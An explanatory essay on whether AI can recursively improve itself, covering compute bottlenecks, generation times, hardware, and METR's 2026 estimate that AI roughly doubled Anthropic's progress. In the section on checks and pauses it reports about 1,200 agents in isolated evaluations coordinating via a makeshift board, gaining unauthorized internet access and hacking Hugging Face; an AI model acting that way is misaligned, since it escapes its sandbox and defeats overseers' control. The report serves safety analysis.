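The first specification uses researchers and raw compute as inputs and gives a σ of 2.58, so the two look like strong substitutes. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

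The two results conflict because compute became cheaper while training runs became much larger. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest training run needs 100 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive. In the first specification, companies seem to be replacing costly researchers with cheap compute. In the second, they are spending a growing share of their money on experiments even though the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages, as we would expect if researchers couldn't do without experiments.

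Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the first specification, but they point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The second specification has a worse problem, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

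Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and prices, and say the results were qualitatively similar. That is true of the second specification, where σ never rose above 0.13. In the first, σ was between 1.49 and 2.77 in most versions, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Since 0.89 is below 1, even the optimistic specification can imply that compute and researchers are complements.

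It matters a great deal how far below 1 the true value is. In the standard formula, if researchers and compute count equally to begin with, unlimited researchers working with fixed compute can multiply research output by at most

*2^(σ/(1 − σ))*

This limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.7, and 512 when it is 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. So a shortage of compute could prevent endless acceleration and still let research go 30 times faster.

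If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra researchers still help less than the basic growth model assumes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes about two-thirds of research output to compute. AI can then multiply only the remaining third, which reduces the returns to research, r, by a factor of about three. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r, before this correction, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The correction lowers even the highest of these to about 0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration.

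### What a theory would do to the compute limit

In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, the number of useful experiments is

*E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)*

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't increase E, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But a theory of intelligence that allowed much smaller experiments would increase x directly.

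Whitfill and Wu note that the value of x doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible, as long as x stays fixed. A theory that raised x once, from 1,000 to 10,000, would therefore speed up research and raise its limit, but not remove that limit. To remove it, the theory would have to keep improving, so that each generation could learn as much as the last from still smaller experiments.

This may not be possible for every kind of idea. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a central question in the debate is whether important advances show up in small models at all. The transformer is an intermediate case, because small experiments show its advantage but understate it.

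Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and comparing their progress. It also offers two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers thought that doubling either one alone would add 5 percent and doubling both would add 100 percent, their answers would imply that researchers and compute are strong complements.

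Ho and Whitfill also propose randomized compute budgets, along with studies of how results change with scale. Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials. Such trials would be much better evidence than 27 observations, but we may not learn much about a company with a thousand times the usual labour from the results of a team with twice the usual labour.

### Shortening the final training run

Eth and Davidson of Forethought consider months-long training and fixed compute the two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion, but they think there are plausible ways around both. In the 180-day example, suppose the last stage consists of 45 days of training and 15 days of checks. A method that needs a quarter of the compute could train the same successor in about 11 days, or a better one in the full 45. The company can't use the whole saving for both, so it has to trade off faster generations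 against larger gains in each one.

A theory could also shorten training by freeing chips. If experiments use 90 percent of a company's research compute and a theory makes nine-tenths of them unnecessary, 81 percent of the compute would be freed. Final runs, which already use the other 10 percent, would then have about nine times as many chips. If the training run could use them all efficiently, it would take five days instead of 45, and the whole generation would take 32 days (6 + 6 + 5 + 15). That is 5.6 times as fast as the original 180 days, above the earlier limit of three.

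The actual saving would be smaller because training has to proceed in steps, each changing the network that the previous step produced. If a run has a million steps and each takes at least a second, it will last more than eleven days however many chips the company owns. Developers can use fewer, larger steps, but this tends to increase the total compute.

Faster progress also makes shorter runs more attractive. Suppose a company must finish its next model by a fixed date and can choose when to start training. If it starts later, it has less time but better methods. If the efficiency of its methods grows continuously at a rate *g*, a run of length *T* achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

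*T × e^(−gT)*

This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. If efficiency triples every year, *g* is about 1.1 and the best run takes about 11 months. If progress were ten times faster, the best run would take 33 days. Growing budgets and better chips also favor starting later, which helps explain why real runs are shorter than 11 months. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the longest training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027.

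Developers could also train from scratch less often. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training, which takes much less time than building a new one, and they can change the software around the model even faster. However, the fastest methods change the least about the system. Ord doubts that an agent could go far by endlessly redesigning the software around an unchanging model. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these workarounds can achieve.

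### Growth when generations get shorter

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, so that every gain starts helping immediately. Ord argues that this hides the importance of generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. People barely notice steps that short, but steps in AI development can last for months.

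Ord asks what it would take for growth to have a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level. If every generation takes the same time, this can't happen. Only a finite number of generations fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second. An asymptote therefore requires two things:

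1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all those generations must add up to more than any finite amount.

Generation time has to shrink quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving it every generation, as in Solomonoff's series, is quick enough. But if the generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the first million take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit even though generation time approaches zero.

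The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary processes. To put numbers on them, we start both at a capability of 1.

In the first process, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth generation, about 25 months in, it has 620 digits. Yet this process has no vertical asymptote, because its generation times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

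In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to capability. This process has an asymptote after about 101 years, but its capability is only about 11 after ten years and around 500 after a century.

Over any period that people care about, the process without an asymptote is far faster. So we can learn little about how dramatic growth will be from whether it has an asymptote. Ord doesn't expect real capability to become infinite, and he acknowledges that classifying growth by its eventual behavior may be misleading if the process reaches a limit first.

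Ord's more useful result is that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching an asymptote. Exponential growth means the same percentage gain in every period. He imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and a further 260,000-fold in the second, but it would still be finite at every date. Steady growth of 10 percent a month would give only a threefold rise each year.

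In the common economic models, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, but Ord shows that it never does if each round takes a fixed time. So a few months of rising growth rates don't show that an asymptote is coming.

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI took over research and generations got shorter. Once generation time reached a minimum, growth might settle at a fast but constant rate, and it would later level off as the remaining improvements ran out. A theory of intelligence could shorten the first phase and lower the minimum generation time, but it couldn't eliminate every delay.

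None of this implies the process would be safe. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, society would face a decade's worth of change every year.

### Checks and deliberate pauses

Some of the delay in each generation is deliberate. Companies have to decide whether a successor is safe enough to do the next round of work, and governments might require them to wait. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month, and pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider similar limits and independent testing of systems before a company uses them internally.

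A pause of fixed length slows a faster process by a larger percentage. A 30-day review would lengthen a 180-day generation by 17 percent, a 72-day generation by 42 percent and a 32-day generation by 94 percent. The review would also set a minimum generation time, which rules out a vertical asymptote in Ord's model.

But a review of fixed length doesn't limit how much better each successor is. A company that had to wait 30 days between models might make each one a larger advance, and Ord's first imaginary process shows how much a few very large steps can add to capability. Limiting the gain between reviews would address this, if someone could measure capability well enough to enforce the limit.

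Checks can also go wrong. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorized access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing this requires better isolated test environments, which take time to build.

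A theory might shorten the checks safely if it predicted how a successor would behave as well as how capable it would be. If it predicted only capability, evaluators would have stronger systems to test, more often, and no better way to test them. The temptation to cut the checks would then be strong, because they would account for most of the remaining delay. Chan and colleagues also warn that, under badly designed rules, a government could abuse the power to delay by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

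### When improvement needs new hardware

So far we have assumed that a company builds each successor with the chips it already has. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare three feedback loops, two of which involve new hardware:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
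| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and print enough new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The percentages are the researchers' own judgments and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. By these estimates, the slower loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, unless they run short of raw materials.

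The delay for chip technology comes mainly from making enough chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but a company needs hundreds of thousands of copies. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the number of chips grew at the same rate, it would take about a year to print as many new chips as there were already. A company could get enough for one large training run sooner by giving that run a larger share of the supply.

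Some hardware improvements take much longer. Ord estimates, for example, that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on today's most advanced chips, would take decades.

A theory of intelligence could help AI systems design better chips, but it would do little to shorten the construction of chip factories. Suppose a new factory takes three years, including three months of design. Eliminating the design work would save about 8 percent of the time. The theory might matter more by helping AI systems get more out of existing chips, which would make new factories less necessary. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion before it reached physical limits. If that is even roughly right, AI systems could improve their own software a great deal before they needed new factories.

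If software progress stalls early, though, the next improvements will have to wait for hardware. They could still come quickly by historical standards, but at first the waits would be many months or years.

### Facts that have to come from observation

The result of a training run depends on the program, the data and the random numbers it starts with. All of these are already in the computer, so a good enough theory could in principle predict the result without the run. An exact prediction might take as much calculation as the training itself, but a designer usually needs only a rough one.

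A theory of learning can't supply evidence about the outside world, even if it specifies how to draw conclusions from that evidence. Solomonoff's ideal predictor has unlimited computing power but still needs data before it can rule anything out. Ord similarly argues that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.

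No theory of intelligence could tell a designer, for example:

- whether a new drug harms one patient in a thousand
- what fraction of the chips from a new manufacturing process will work
- what the staff of a particular hospital know but have never written down
- how people will try to misuse a new AI system after its release

A system could infer some of these from existing records, and a better theory would let it infer more. The system could also choose more informative experiments and so run fewer. But a side effect that takes two years to appear can't be observed any sooner. A simulation can replace some of the waiting only if earlier observations have shown that it is accurate.

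How much this slows recursive self-improvement depends on what each successor has to be good at. AI agents can test many software changes entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. They also note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, so developers will need other sources of data.

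*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. An AI system might design much better successors every few weeks while its knowledge of medicine improved only as fast as hospitals and laboratories produced new results.

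## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

During 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published many figures on how much AI helps with AI development. The figures measure four different things:

- how much code AI writes
- how many research tasks AI leads
- how much faster researchers get their work done
- how much faster new models become more capable

A large gain in one of these may produce only a small gain in the next. Researchers can write eight times as much code and learn little from most of it, and a team that finishes its experiments in half the time may still have to wait three months for a training run. Growth in capability matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it also depends on chips, staff and luck, so it is hard to tell how much of it AI caused.

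### Time saved and code written

Experiments are the most direct way to measure how much time AI saves, but they have become difficult to run. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, asks software developers to bring real tasks from their own projects and randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. Its second study began in August 2025 with 10 developers from an earlier study and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had changed the time the new developers took by about 4 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect.

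METR believes the true effect is larger. A developer who expects AI to save a whole day on a task has a good reason to keep that task out of a study that might make them do it without AI. The experiment therefore loses the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks AI from late 2025 probably made developers faster, but it couldn't say by how much and is changing the study's design.

A company can survey its staff instead, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed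 up substantially before AI could do all of it.

In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work. It also said that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024.

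Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person has.

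A simple model shows how eight times the code could mean about twice the research:

*output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)*

Here *s* is the importance of coding relative to everything else a researcher does. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, which is 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if it is a half. But if AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 or 2. So to estimate the increase in research output, we need to know how the code has changed as well as how many lines there are.

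Anthropic's staff had earlier reported that Claude made them four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including thinking, writing and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

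### Tasks that AI leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that people still supervised this work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

By itself, the 26 percent is weak evidence of a large speedup. If Claude took a quarter of the work completely off researchers' hands, and they spent the saved time on the rest, they would finish the same total in 75 percent of the time, making them 1.33 times as fast. Supervising Claude would reduce that gain. However, the 26 percent leaves out Claude's help on tasks that people lead, and that help could matter more.

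In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, three agents might spend a day testing three versions of an idea that a good researcher would have quickly dismissed. OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

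### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November, most company-wide figures came from the companies themselves. METR then published an assessment of Anthropic, based on work there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment but didn't pay for it. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, although Anthropic and other companies have given it free use of their models.

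METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the public version at length. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

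METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also had figures on staff, training compute, code and spending on AI agents. Its researchers interviewed about 15 key people and frequently met the two people at Anthropic who they thought knew most about measuring the speed-up. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive.

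The part of the analysis that METR could publish goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the AECI, which is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. METR looked at how the scores of Anthropic's models rose over time. It included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists by their codenames, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.
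3. It compared the rate of growth before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
4. It looked for causes other than AI. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted.

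METR combined this with the evidence it couldn't publish. Its best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would account for the increase from 1 to 1.8 times the old rate, and other causes for the rest. The share is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

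The timing fits this explanation. 80,000 Hours notes that the acceleration seems to begin around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But several things changed at Anthropic in the same year, so timing alone is weak evidence. The people METR interviewed said AI helps mainly as an assistant, and that there were some signs it would soon contribute more on its own.

According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept the twofold estimate, though some disagreement remains.

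### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

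Even if the employees were right, the company might not progress much more than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill attribute about two-thirds of research output to compute and one-third to labour. On those figures, 12 times the labour with the same compute would multiply research output by

*12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3*

The close match with METR's estimate may be a coincidence, but it shows that the large difference between the two numbers isn't enough reason to dismiss either one. We also can't multiply a company's progress by the figure its employees report in a poll.

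METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If METR is right, the shortage of experiments that worried Whitfill and Wu isn't yet severe at Anthropic. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

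The finding also doesn't show whether AI could sustain the acceleration without new chips. Anthropic was still adding training compute, though no faster than before, whereas the basic growth model keeps the number of chips fixed.

### Objections and replies

Ord explains the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year in the past and 19 points in the latest year. If 5 of those 19 points came from one unusually large run, the other 14 are only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord gets the same ratio when he adjusts Anthropic's actual scores for Mythos.

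METR's finding about compute doesn't fully resolve his objection. A company's compute can grow at a steady rate on average while its largest runs come in bursts, and one burst may fall just inside the period we are measuring. The unreleased models do rule out a stronger version of the objection, that Mythos was a single step and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi says one could argue this from the public models alone, but the argument fails once the later models are included. Ord's 1.4 is itself an acceleration, and it lies within the range that METR considers plausible.

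Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were just the main evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This may well be true, but nobody outside the two organizations can judge how strong that evidence is.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

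Another objection is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when we compare its models with its rivals'. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking it with public data. When METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, almost every version gave a figure of around two.

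METR's measurement also depends on its baseline, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR measured and coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So the pace of AI progress can almost double without AI doing much of the research.

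Progress in AI capabilities seems to have moved to a faster rate in 2024 and stayed there. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, three of which showed a speed-up. For those three, a pair of straight lines predicted new data better than the other candidates, including a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. METR thinks Anthropic's present acceleration may itself be increasing, but one year of data is very little for distinguishing a single speed-up from a continuing one.

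Finally, the AECI covers tasks that are easy to grade. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at judging open questions, so Anthropic's models may have improved less at research than on benchmarks. Benchmarks could also understate progress. METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

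### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which is the point where AI speeds up its research enough for it to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether it has crossed this line depends on small differences between uncertain estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Speed of progress compared with the past |
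|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its August risk report | less than 2 times |
| METR, from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores, in November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Ord, from the same scores | about 1.4 times |

METR's November figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, so estimates of the speedup depend heavily on unpublished data. In August, Anthropic could truthfully have described a figure of 1.97 as "less than 2", but most readers would have imagined something much lower. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according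 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's assessment makes Anthropic's position in August and September look doubtful, but not plainly wrong. The threshold concerns the speed-up that AI causes. METR's central estimate implies that AI had raised the rate of AI development to about 1.8 times its old level, which is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

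Anthropic has since also said that it has crossed the threshold, 80,000 Hours reports. The statement is in its latest filing for a planned public share sale, which must describe the company's business and risks to investors. Anthropic bases the claim on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and adds only that it is evaluating the implications.

A company that admits it has crossed the line commits itself to expensive precautions, but investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads an October version of the filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan. The admission is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic believes than of the exact speed-up.

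OpenAI uses a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. A sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that rating.

In the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI defined "High" as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If that definition still applies, the rating is a claim about helping researchers rather than replacing them. It doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI now develops models. OpenAI has published no counterpart to METR's estimate for Anthropic, so we don't know whether the two companies have sped up by similar amounts.

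### How forecasters have responded

Several researchers changed their forecasts after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build it within the next year. METR's finding also puts the speedup a few months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI progress doubles in speed in early 2027.

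Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index of AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the result depends heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line through 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August reaches 51 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later. If the odds (the share that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) keep growing by the same factor every six months, the share is above 90 percent in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

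Chan and colleagues were more guarded in September. Chan's co-authors include two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and two senior company figures, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group's mid-2028 date for months-long AI research projects was only a tentative extrapolation, and they lacked direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold AI back. METR's search for bottlenecks is the closest to such evidence so far, but it covers only one company over one year.

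Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. Pachocki favours continued development, with coordinated slowdowns when confidence in safety requires them. Naam's view that the feedback is still several times too weak to sustain itself is compatible with a doubling in speed. A speed-up of that size could level off once AI has taken over the tasks it does well.

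Many of the people who have changed their views most work on AI risk and talk to one another, so they aren't a random sample of experts. Their willingness to admit a specific mistake counts in their favour, particularly Greenblatt's, since he had given numbers in advance. But METR's conclusion relied heavily on redacted evidence, so people who changed their views because of that conclusion were partly trusting METR. Their agreement therefore doesn't amount to several independent confirmations of the result.

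### Theory or experiment

No public evidence links the acceleration to a theory of intelligence. Pachocki says AI is largely grown rather than designed. Researchers can identify individual mechanisms in a large model, but they may not be able to fully explain how the whole model works. He compares this to neuroscience, where researchers understand some functions of the brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. A company with a theory that could predict the results of its designs wouldn't be in this position.

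The interviews at Anthropic suggest that AI speeds up research by making ideas easier to test. According to 80,000 Hours, one researcher credited some of the team's best leads to being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 10 percent chance of working, trying one will usually fail, but trying ten gives a 65 percent chance that at least one works, even if the researchers get no better at predicting which. The 2024 acceleration also seems to have come from trial and error, since Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which developers improved largely by experiment.

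Partial theories may still have contributed to the speed-up. Scaling laws and rules for transferring settings from small models reduce the compute each experiment needs, and an AI agent can use them as easily as a person can. METR examined Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, and those records might help determine whether a few large ideas or many small ones produced the recent gains. But Anthropic has chosen not to reveal exactly what is causing its speed-up, so outsiders can't rule out that an unpublished theoretical advance contributed.
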